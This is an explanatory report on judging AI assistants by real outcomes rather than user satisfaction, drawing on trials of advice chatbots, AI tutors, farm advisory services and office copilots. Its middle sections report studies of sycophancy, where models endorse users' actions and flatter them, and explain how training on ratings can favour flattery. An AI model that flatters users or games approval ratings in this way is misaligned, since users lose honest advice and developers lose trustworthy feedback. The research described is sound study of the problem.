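Personalised advice did slightly better than unpersonalised advice. When the chatbot had people's details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. Following personalised advice was also associated with a slightly larger increase in how much people said the advice had helped, so here users' judgements matched the well-being scores. Even so, personalised advice only raised people's well-being to the level of the hobby group's.

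The trial tested only one conversation and measured its effects over only two or three weeks. Someone who takes advice to retrain as a nurse may be poorer and more tired for two years before she is better off. The trial also provides little evidence about harm, because a separate model screened GPT-4o's messages and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked dangerous. It did not cover people who return to a chatbot every day or who are in a crisis.

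### Students who feel that they have learned

In teaching, a test can show within the hour whether a pleasant lesson was also useful. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at university. The researchers randomly assigned students either to hear a lecture from an experienced and highly rated instructor or to work on problems in groups with feedback from the instructor. Both groups received the same content and handouts. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the groups later swapped methods and took a 12-question test.

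Students learned more in the active class but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to effort. Struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it, while a fluent lecture makes the subject seem easy. In interviews, students complained that the active classes were "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, the researchers advise teachers to keep the active method but to "sell it" by explaining that the struggle is a sign of learning.

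Results from other classes are less consistent. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey with results similar to the physics study's. In classes with much group work, 67.5% of students felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The students were not randomly assigned, so the classes may have differed in other ways. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) found that students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data knew more afterwards than students who used ready-made data, but were no more satisfied. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they had learned more from the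 active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students may be better judges of their own learning because they have studied for years.

An evaluator therefore can't assume either that students always underrate hard work or that they rate it correctly, so she needs a test.

An AI tutor can make practice easier than a lecturer can, because it can do the exercise for the student. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without help. One group practised with their books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

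| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | That they had learned no less |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | That they had done better in the exam |

Both groups were too optimistic. Students with GPT Base had often asked for the solution, which got them through the exercise but taught them little. Students with GPT Tutor avoided the loss but did not make the gain they thought they had.

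The practice scores are measured outcomes, yet they were as misleading as the students' opinions. Replacing a survey with a measurement doesn't help if the measurement comes too early. A critic could argue that these students will have AI throughout their lives, so the practice score is more realistic than the exam. That is a fair point about tasks people will always do with an assistant, but a weaker one about school mathematics, which students need partly to notice when an assistant's answer is wrong.

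### Answers that agree with the user

Someone asked on Reddit whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

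*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned to receive replies that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source of those replies more, and were more willing to use it again.

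In the live chats, approval made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to write a letter to the other person in the dispute. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% of those written after an approving one.

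These results are intentions and letters written during a study, and nobody checked whether the participants in the live chats later made up with their friends. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of approval and disapproval. For the imagined disputes, the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. But the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been in the right and had no need to apologise.

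A later trial included the missing neutral chatbot and lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

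People found the flattering version more helpful and more understanding than the others, and felt better after talking to it. But after the three weeks, they were no more likely than users of the neutral version to feel understood by other people. They were also less satisfied with their real-world interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before, so the change was in how they experienced that time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends, who need things explained and sometimes disagree, compare badly with a chatbot that always seems to understand.

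The difference is only 0.2 SD, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so another trial needs to confirm it. People's general mood was no worse with the flattering version than with the others. Still, an evaluator who had only the end-of-conversation ratings would have chosen the flattering version, although nothing the researchers measured outside the conversations favoured it.

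Users can partly tell comfort from usefulness when asked about each separately, but a thumbs-up doesn't record the difference. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated either a flattering or a neutral chatbot for different kinds of support. The flattering one scored much higher for care and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical information. In a third experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

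### How training on ratings weakens them

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them. They collect people's preferences between answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. If people like flattery, this training can raise ratings much faster than it raises benefit, and it can eventually lower benefit.

Suppose that a user's rating of an answer is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, both in points. The untrained model's answers average 5 points for usefulness and 0 for flattery. Usefulness varies little from answer to answer, with an SD of 0.5, while flattery varies more, with an SD of 1, and the two are unrelated. The developer picks out answers that users rated 2 points above average and trains the model to imitate them. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the share of those 2 points that comes from usefulness is

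0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

The imitated answers are therefore 0.4 points more useful and 1.6 points more flattering than average. Selection increases flattery more than usefulness because the answers differ most in how flattering they are.

The developer then trains the model further, and it begins to write answers unlike any it gave before. The model's knowledge limits how useful these answers can be, but agreeing with someone requires no knowledge. Suppose the next one-point rise in its rating comes entirely from flattery, and each point of flattery later lowers the user's welfare by half a point, for example because she does not apologise to a friend when she should.

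| | Usefulness | Flattery | Rating | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After imitating the top-rated answers | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| After further training | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Before training, answers that users rated one point higher were on average 0.2 points more useful, so the ratings contained some information about usefulness. In the last round, an additional point of rating brought no additional usefulness. If flattery were harmless, the later benefit would equal usefulness and rise from 5.0 to 5.4, but the ratings would still have risen by 3 points.

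The result depends on what users know when they rate an answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out at once whether it works, so useful and useless answers get very different ratings. If usefulness had an SD of 2 in the example, its share would be 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, and training on ratings would mostly make the model more useful. The danger is greatest for advice about marriages, careers and health, where the user may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

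OpenAI describes a similar process in its account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test before launch also used these ratings, so it rewarded the same fault as the training did.

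Cheng and colleagues think that training on satisfaction has probably made models more flattering in general, and that developers have little reason to resist because flattered users come back. Their experiments show that people prefer agreement, but they did not trace how that preference affects a model during training. OpenAI's quick withdrawal also suggests that flattery can hurt developers when it becomes obvious. Milder flattery, which users take for good judgement, is less risky for them.

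### Whether feeling better is a benefit

So far, satisfaction has served as a poor substitute for something else. A defender of satisfaction surveys could object that this gets welfare wrong:

1. How people feel is part of how well their lives go.
2. Satisfied users feel better because of the assistant.
3. Users know better than anyone else how they feel.
4. A satisfaction survey therefore measures a real benefit, and an evaluator who looks only at exam scores or harvests leaves it out.

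Medicine offers a good test of this argument because doctors can take physical measurements and also ask patients how they feel. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, studied 46 patients with asthma, of whom 39 completed the trial. On each of 12 visits to the clinic, patients received either an inhaler with albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), an inhaler with no drug, fake acupuncture, or nothing, with the order randomized. Over the next two hours, staff repeatedly measured how much air the patients could blow out in one second. The patients also rated their improvement from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a percentage.

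| | Increase in air blown out in one second | Improvement that patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Fake acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| Nothing | 7.1% | 21% |

The placebos helped the patients' lungs no more than leaving them untreated did. Yet patients reported about as much relief from the placebos as from the drug, and more than twice as much as they did without treatment.

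The defender can cite this as support. Breathlessness is frightening, so a patient who feels less of it is better off in that respect, regardless of measured lung function. An American government summary of the trial, *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, names relief of distress as a goal of treatment alongside better lung function. Wechsler and colleagues likewise mention that social scientists distinguish between treating a disease, meaning the physiology, and treating an illness, meaning the patient's experience of the disease.

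It is less certain that the patients felt as much relief as they reported. They rated how much each treatment had improved their symptoms, but nobody asked how breathless they were beforehand. The scale also couldn't record worsening. Wechsler and colleagues doubt that patients exaggerated to please them, because even untreated patients reported some improvement. But politeness could still explain part of the further 24 points that the placebo inhaler added, since patients may feel more obliged to report improvement after being treated.

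Even if the relief was entirely real, it may not have lasted. A patient whose airways are still narrow may feel fine at the clinic and struggle for breath that night. This matters even on the view, held by some philosophers, that welfare consists only of feelings, because tomorrow's feelings count as well as today's. Someone who holds that view has as much reason as anyone to follow patients for longer than two hours.

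Showing that users feel better *because of* the assistant also requires a comparison group. Patients reported a 45% improvement with the placebo inhaler and 21% with no treatment, so the inhaler accounted for at most 24 points. Likewise, people who enjoy talking to a chatbot about their problems might have enjoyed talking about their hobbies just as much. Even when the only benefit at issue is how users feel, a survey of satisfied users can't show how they would have felt otherwise.

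Users know best how they feel, but their ratings of an assistant also reflect what they believe about it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who ask for advice usually want a view that isn't just their own, and these participants were satisfied partly because they thought they had received one. Many of them might have valued that satisfaction less if they had known how the model worked.

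The defender is right about some uses. A lonely man who wants half an hour of pleasant conversation, and gets it, has benefited in the way he wanted. An evaluator who ignored his enjoyment would miss most of what the assistant did for him. If he later sees less of his friends, the evaluator should weigh that loss against his enjoyment, which was still real.

Even if satisfaction is a benefit, it may not be a good basis for choosing between products. Albuterol improved the patients' breathing nearly three times as much as the placebo inhaler did, but their reports of improvement differed by only 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A clinic that relied on those reports would have had no reason to prefer the drug.

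## Yield in trials of advice to farmers

In the asthma trial, researchers could check patients' reports with a breathing test within two hours. But advice given to a farmer in June affects the harvest months later, and only if the farmer understands it, can afford to follow it and has suitable weather. Economists have studied this process in dozens of randomised trials of phone calls, text messages, videos and visits. Few of the services they tested used AI, but a farm chatbot's advice depends on the same conditions.

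### From advice to profit

Advice changes a farmer's *yield* (harvest per hectare) by changing what she knows and then what she does, and her yield changes her profit. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, reviewed 41 evaluations in *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023). Many of the programmes improved farmers' knowledge and practices, but only 12 improved yields or profits. Of ten studies of phones, videos and similar technology, eight found improvements in knowledge, practices or both, and four found higher yields.

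Farmers do not always learn from the advice they receive. In one of the Indian trials that J-PAL reviewed, text messages about a flood-tolerant rice seed changed neither what farmers knew nor what they planted. AI advisers have a similar problem. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* describes a survey of 800 users in Kenya and Bihar in which a third of the farmers did not find the information easy to understand, although 30% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification.

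Farmers who understand the advice may be unable to act on it. Half the people in that survey who had not applied the advice said they lacked money or could not get the supplies they needed.

Farmers can also adopt a new practice without much change in their yields. In Ethiopia, adding videos to the government's usual extension work led more farmers to adopt the recommended techniques, but yields improved little. The researchers suspect that the government had picked techniques that did not address these farmers' main problems. In Sierra Leone, free seed of an improved rice variety raised yields only for farmers who also received advice on growing it.

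Finally, a higher yield may not increase a farmer's profit. Seaweed farmers in Bali ignored recommendations that would have increased their yields but reduced their profits. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended the amount of fertiliser that produced the most maize, which was considerably more than the amount that earned farmers the most money.

Because each step loses some farmers, average effects tend to be small even when the advice is good. If a phone service persuades an extra 5 farmers in every 100 to adopt a practice that raises yields by 20%, the average yield among everyone offered the service rises by only 1%. Detecting a gain that small requires thousands of farmers and accurate yield measurements.

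### Weighing a harvest and measuring a field

Yield is the harvest divided by the area of the field, and farmers can be wrong about both. Suppose a farmer harvests 1,000 kg of maize from a field she thinks is 0.4 hectares. Her yield is 1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500 kg per hectare. A researcher who walks around the field with a GPS device finds that it covers 0.5 hectares, so the yield is only 2,000 kg per hectare. Her figure is 25% higher than the researcher's, and few advisory services change yields by that much.

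An error in reported field size, like an overstated harvest, biases a randomised comparison only if it differs between the groups. An advice service that recommends fertiliser by the hectare may teach its users to measure their fields. If they then correctly report 0.5 hectares while control farmers with identical fields and harvests report 0.4, the service will appear to have cut yields by 20%.

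Harvests are even harder to measure than land. Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2019), in *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground*, explain that surveys in poorer countries have traditionally relied on what farmers report. Researchers sometimes harvest and weigh the crop from a small sample of the field, called a *crop cut*, but they rarely weigh the harvest of a whole plot. Satellites are a cheaper alternative. They record the light that leaves reflect, and a statistical model fitted to crop cuts predicts yield from those readings.

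For *Could the debate be over?*, Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell visited 440 maize-growing households in eastern Uganda in 2015 and 2016 and chose one plot at random from each. They compared the farmer's report for each plot with crop cuts of part or all of the plot and with a satellite estimate. Every method used the area measured by GPS, so any disagreement came from the estimates of the harvest. In the World Bank's *A new twist on the inverse scale-productivity relationship in African agriculture*, Kilic and Gourlay write that yields based on farmers' reports were on average at least 85% higher than those from crop cuts and satellites.

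Farmers rounded their harvests, left out crop damage, and had trouble adding up maize gathered on several occasions and in different conditions. They did not seem to be confusing the plot with the whole farm. The overestimates were largest on small plots, so by farmers' reports small plots produced more per hectare than large ones, as economists had long believed. The difference disappeared when researchers measured yields with crop cuts or satellites.

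The error depends on plot size, so it can differ between the groups in a trial if advice leads farmers to plant more or less land. A researcher can't fix this by dividing every report by 1.85.

Farmers' reports of their practices contain errors too. *Estimating the direct and indirect effects of improved seed adoption on yields* (2025) compares Ethiopian farmers' statements about their maize seed with DNA tests. Some farmers were growing improved varieties without knowing it. An analyst who relies on their statements counts them as growers of traditional seed, which raises that group's average harvest and makes improved seed look less effective. Errors in reported seed type reduced the estimated yield gain from improved seed by 25%.

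### Phone advice in Odisha

Ama Krushi is a free phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. It sends weekly recorded messages on topics such as seed, fertiliser and pests, and farmers can record questions for agronomists to answer. Precision Development, a non-profit, built it with the state government and later handed it over. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 13,675 rice farmers, half of whom received access to the service.

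The researchers surveyed only the first 5,204 recruits after the harvests of 2021 and 2022 and used satellites to estimate yields for everyone. To limit the spread of advice to control farmers, they gave access to no more than 15% of farming households in each local government area, according to Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025).

Access to the advice improved the early steps toward higher yields. In the first year, farmers with access scored 0.11 SD higher on a test of farming knowledge, and their reported practices were 0.07 to 0.10 SD closer to the recommendations. More of them bought fresh seed and applied zinc, for example, but the share using each practice rose by a few percentage points at most.

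Over the two seasons, the harvests that farmers reported produced these results:

| | Control group | Effect of access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice area | 0.83 hectares | +0.015 hectares | +1.8% |
| Yield | 3,047 kg per hectare | +53 kg per hectare | +1.7% |
| Harvest | 2,468 kg | +102 kg | +4.1% |

The evidence for a larger harvest is stronger than the evidence for a higher yield. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the service had no effect. After a correction for testing several outcomes, the p-value was 0.012 for the harvest but 0.18 for the yield, so the yield gain could easily be due to chance.

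Harvests may have risen more than yields because farmers planted more rice. A yield 1.7% higher on 1.8% more land gives about 3.6% more rice, which is most of the 4.1% increase in harvests. The increase in area was too small to distinguish from zero across the whole sample, but it was clearer among farmers who had started with below-average yields. In the first year, these farmers planted an extra 0.036 hectares, enough to account for about 60% of their 157 kg gain. If that land would otherwise have grown something else, part of the extra rice replaced another crop.

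The effect of access depended heavily on the weather. In areas with extremely heavy rain in 2021, farmers with access reported harvests 9% larger than those of control farmers. Where a river flooded the fields early in the 2022 season, access made almost no difference. Cole and colleagues suggest that the service could help farmers drain their fields, fight pests or reapply fertiliser after rain, but offered no useful advice to farmers whose crops were already submerged by a river.

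The researchers collected data on profit only for the first season, from 1,929 farmers interviewed in person. Access to the service raised estimated profit by 326 rupees (about $4), or 4% of the control group's average of 7,707 rupees. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1,493 rupees (19%) to an increase of 2,146 rupees (28%). The researchers had expected this imprecision because they had calculated beforehand that they would need about ten times as many farmers to measure the effect on profit well.

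Profit is hard to measure partly because these families sold only about a third of their rice and presumably ate or stored the rest, so an analyst has to choose a price for the unsold rice. Farmers typically received 14 rupees per kilogram but would have paid 29 in a shop. The choice between these prices affects both the size of the estimated gain and whether a farm seems profitable.

Even a $4 gain would be an excellent return on a service that cost under $1 per farmer in 2021. Using the average profit estimate, benefits were about six times costs, but the interval runs from −29 to 41 times. Precision Development puts the long-run return at 9 to 15 times the cost, using the estimated profit gain in areas of heavy rain and assuming that such rain affects 6% of farmers in an average year. On the researchers' preferred measure of profit, the lower end of the interval for this long-run return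 is above 3 times the cost. But they had not designed the trial to compare areas by weather, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, the profit gain in areas of heavy rain was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece based on the trial, calls such services "proven" and cost-effective. The trial gives good evidence of better knowledge and larger reported harvests, but it does not establish whether the average farmer earned more. Two of the four researchers, Harigaya and Zhu, worked for Precision Development, and Cole is an unpaid member of its board. But the team registered its analysis plan before the first follow-up survey and published satellite results that only partly support the survey.

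### Checking the harvests by satellite

Satellite estimates avoid the risk that grateful farmers exaggerate their harvests. Before the first season, the researchers mapped the boundary of each farmer's main rice plot by GPS. They made 1,247 crop cuts over the two seasons and used them to train a model that predicts yield from satellite images.

The main plot was only 0.14 hectares on average, less than 15% of a farmer's rice land, so its yield is not directly comparable with the yield of the whole farm. The researchers therefore calculated three yields for the main plot alone, using the same farmers each time. The estimated effects of access to the service were:

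| How the researchers calculated yield | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harvest ÷ area reported that season | +3.5% | +1.9% |
| Reported harvest ÷ area mapped in 2021 | +2.4% | −0.2% |
| Satellite prediction for the mapped plot | +0.9% | −0.3% |

Only the satellite estimate for 2021 is clearly different from zero. The choice of area measurement also greatly changed the calculated yield, as in the maize field example. In 2021, the control group's yield was 2,936 kg per hectare using the area farmers reported and 4,353 kg per hectare using the mapped area.

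Cole and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the disagreement in 2022. They mapped the plots just before the 2021 season, and farmers may have planted a different part of their land the next year. The satellite estimate would then include bare ground or another crop, and dividing the new harvest by the old area would give the wrong yield. This fits the table, where both methods that use the old map show no gain in 2022 and the method that uses the new area shows a gain.

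But farmers in both groups could have moved their rice, and the survey found no clear difference between the groups in the area they planted on the main plot. Outdated maps would add noise and dilute a real gain, but they wouldn't necessarily eliminate it. The two estimates from reported harvests are also so imprecise that each falls within the other's confidence interval. Chance may explain both the gap between them and the apparent gain of 1.9%.

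The satellite model makes large errors on individual plots. When Cole and colleagues tested it on crop cuts they had not used to train it, its root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical miss, was 1,194 kg per hectare. That is more than a third of the average yield in the training data, 3,227 kg per hectare. The model is therefore of little use for estimating one farmer's harvest, but averaging over thousands of plots in a trial largely removes random errors.

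The model also predicts too little for the best fields and too much for the worst, and averaging doesn't remove this error. Its predictions are *compressed*, meaning they vary less than real yields do. Suppose the model shrinks every difference to a third of its true size. If the control group really averages 3,000 kg and the group with advice 3,060 kg, the model will show a gain of 20 kg instead of 60, however many fields the researchers include.

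Compression may therefore explain why the satellite gain in 2021 was smaller than the gains from reported harvests. It can't explain the 2022 result, because shrinking a gain does not turn it into zero or a loss. The model may also have missed some of the benefit because it was trained on few damaged fields. In the 2022 survey, farmers with access to the service were about 10% less likely to say they had lost more than half their rice, so the advice may have helped most in damaged fields.

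Farmers' reports showed a gain in both 2021 and 2022, but satellite data showed one only in 2021, and the researchers had to explain why it was missing in 2022. Precision Development says that the satellite data rule out differences in how the two groups reported their harvests, but that claim is too strong for 2022.

### Other trials of advice by phone

The 1.7% gain in Odisha is at the low end of what other digital services have achieved. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) combined results from seven programmes in Asia and Africa and found an average yield gain of about 4%. Cole and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. The Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023) discloses that Kremer is an unpaid board member of the organisation behind Ama Krushi.

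An average yield gain of 4% can include services that have no effect. Fafchamps and Minten (2012) tested a service that sent market prices and weather forecasts to Indian farmers' phones, and found no effect on farming practices, crop losses or sales. Farmers had more information but did not change their practices, so the service failed before it could affect yields.

In Gujarat, Cole and Fernando (2021) tested the voice service on which Ama Krushi was modelled. Cotton farmers trusted the advice and adopted recommended inputs, but Cole and Fernando found no consistent gains in yield or profit. Here the failure came later, after farmers had adopted the inputs, so a survey of trust or practices would have missed it.

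Gains can also disappear, so an evaluation that stops after one harvest may report a success that doesn't last. In one of the Kenyan trials in J-PAL's review, sugarcane farmers who received text reminders at the right points in the season had yields 8% higher than other farmers' in the first season. The gain was gone in the second season, possibly because of the weather or management problems at the company that bought the cane.

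Many people hope that AI will improve on these results by tailoring advice to each farm. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024) tested tailored advice from human experts in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*. Farmers in 257 villages in India and Kenya received advice over three seasons. In half of the villages, farmers could send photographs of their crops, and agronomists replied with advice for the field shown, usually within two days. Farmers in the other villages, the active control group, received general advice.

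Farmers who received personalised advice found it no more relevant or personal than the other farmers found theirs. Their knowledge, yields, profits and incomes were no better, and their practices were nearly the same, though they used slightly less fertiliser and pesticide. Perceptions and outcomes agreed in this trial, since personalising the advice improved neither. The trial shows only that personalisation added very little. It doesn't show that advice is useless, because both groups received it.

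Within the trial, however, farmers who *felt* that their messages were personal knew more and followed more of the recommendations than similar farmers who did not feel that way. Farmers who received and read many messages also did better, whether or not the messages were personal. Ceballos and colleagues conclude that services should try to engage farmers more. That may be right, but these comparisons were not randomised. The researchers could match farmers only on recorded characteristics, which may not fully capture how keen a farmer is.

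### AI advisers and their multiples

The gains claimed for AI advisers can be more than ten times those in these trials. Virtual Agronomist is a WhatsApp service that recommends fertiliser for individual plots. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, it has produced "yield increases of 1.6 times" and profit gains of up to 4.7 times. If the first figure means yields rose to 1.6 times their former level, the gain is 60%, or 15 times the average in the seven digital programmes.

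The World Bank article gives no method or comparison group for these figures. *Virtual Agronomist* (2025), from iSDA, the non-profit that runs the service, reports an average first-season gain of about 50% "compared to traditional practices", but it describes neither random assignment nor a control group. It also doesn't say whether the comparison is with the same farmers in earlier years or with their neighbours. Africa Science News' *Digital Agriculture Units Key to Unlocking $500 Billion Annual Growth* repeats a range of 1.4 to 1.9 times and attributes the service to Precision Development, the organisation behind Ama Krushi.

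News stories about individual farmers compare yields before and after the farmer started using a tool. iAfrica reports that the yield of Henry Gichobi, a Kenyan rice farmer, rose from 63 to 113 bags per hectare in the three years after he adopted the tool. That is a 79% increase, but rainfall, seed and his own experience may also have changed, and he may have sought advice after an unusually bad harvest.

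Large gains on some fields are nevertheless plausible. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* describes an area of northern Nigeria where farmers harvest one to two tons of maize per hectare, although the land could produce more than five. They use less than half of the recommended nitrogen. A farmer there who bought much more fertiliser and applied it well could increase her yield by half. Most of that gain would come from the fertiliser, though, and a farmer who got the same advice but couldn't afford the fertiliser would harvest no extra maize.

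Multiples of profit are even harder to interpret. "Up to 4.7 times" describes the best case, not the average, and a small gain can be a large multiple if the initial profit was tiny. For example, a farmer whose profit rises from $10 to $47 earns 4.7 times as much but gains $37. In the parts of Odisha with heavy rain, the control group's average profit was slightly below zero, so the estimated gain of 2,240 rupees can't be expressed as a meaningful multiple.

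A large gain among people who follow advice can also be consistent with a small average gain. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *NextGen agroadvisory boosts Ethiopian wheat yields by 38%* describes digital fertiliser advice that reached over 50,000 farmers, of whom 16.6% adopted it. Suppose that the advice really did raise the adopters' yields by 38%, that none of them would have changed their fertiliser without it, and that the other farmers gained nothing. The average gain among everyone reached would be

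0.166 × 38% = 6.3%

If the advice led one farmer in 15 to follow it, a 60% gain for followers would produce an average gain of 4%, which is much closer to the results of the randomised trials. The 60% figure is useful to a farmer who is sure she can afford the fertiliser and will follow the whole plan, but a ministry that pays for every farmer on the list needs the average.

A chatbot could still do better than recorded phone messages, because farmers can ask it about their own problems and get an answer within seconds. Several organisations are preparing or running trials that will measure its effect on yields. Until the results are out, the multiples show at most how well some farmers who followed the advice did, and the trials of older services are a better guide to the average farmer's results.

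## Time saved, value produced and income earned

Office work is hard to measure directly, so evaluators of AI at work usually ask users how much time the assistant saves them. Managers tend to call the answer a productivity gain, a phrase that can refer to four different quantities. *Speed* is how quickly a user finishes a given task. *Value* is how much the user's whole week of work is worth to the people it is done for. *Output* is what the user's organisation delivers, and *income* is what the user earns. A gain in speed need not lead to a gain in any of the other three, just as a higher yield need not raise a farmer's profit.

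### Three times faster and 5% more valuable

Suppose an analyst's work is worth £50 an hour to her employer, or £2,000 for a 40-hour week. She gets an AI assistant that doesn't help with her analysis but is very good at building interactive charts. She now spends 36 hours a week on analysis and 4 hours on a set of charts that would have taken her 84 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 84 = 120 hours, so she can truthfully say that she works three times as fast.

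Her colleagues like the charts, but would value them at only £300. She would never have made them by hand, because that would have taken 84 hours. Her week is now worth £1,800 + £300 = £2,100, a gain of 5%. If the charts were worth less than £200, she would be producing less value than before despite working three times as fast.

Even if she finishes her analysis sooner, the organisation may not gain any value and she may not earn more. If the analysis goes into a report that waits a month for a director's signature, the organisation publishes no sooner than before. Her salary stays the same unless someone decides to raise it.

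Even her speedup depends on which tasks she has in mind. The assistant saves her no time on the 40 hours of analysis she would have done without AI, but it makes her three times as fast at the work she actually did. The survey question "How much faster are you?" doesn't specify which work to count, so she could give either answer. Value can also increase more than speed if AI lets someone do important work that she could not have done at all.

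### What technical workers say about speed and value

METR, whose trial found that AI slowed down a group of 16 programmers who felt it had sped them up, tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and half regularly used Claude Code, an AI programming agent. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The medians on three questions about value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

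The three questions about value measured the same quantity in different ways. One asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked about the fraction of the value. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. Respondents' estimates of their own value gain therefore depend partly on the wording.

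METR had expected a gap between speed and value, because people given a powerful tool start doing things that the tool makes easy. It was surprised that the gap was not larger. Some respondents may have reported speed when asked about value.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could compare two of these claims with the respondents' public work, and judged both overstated, although some of their valuable work may not be public. Two other claims didn't fit METR's impression of what AI agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The last two respondents gave too little information for METR to judge their claims. These seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the typical respondent.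 METR considers the medians plausible, but thinks people might have given lower figures after more reflection.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. The respondents were also an unusual group, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to finish a long questionnaire.

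Despite these problems, METR recommends that AI companies run more such surveys, because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and are easy to run among a company's own staff. The alternatives also have faults. AI models often do better on benchmarks than in real work, and records of use come from people who chose to use the tool. Randomised trials are expensive, increasingly so as AI improves, because someone has to do the control group's tasks the slow way. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over workers. A manager sees more of what a team delivers, but must also guess what it would have delivered without AI.

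### Minutes saved in British ministries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 12 public bodies gave licences to 20,000 employees. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) points out that this figure comes from users' own estimates and that the experiment had no formal comparison group.

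One of the 12 bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, examined the value of the time saved more closely. For its report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the result, and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If they had discarded the result or would not otherwise have done the task, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

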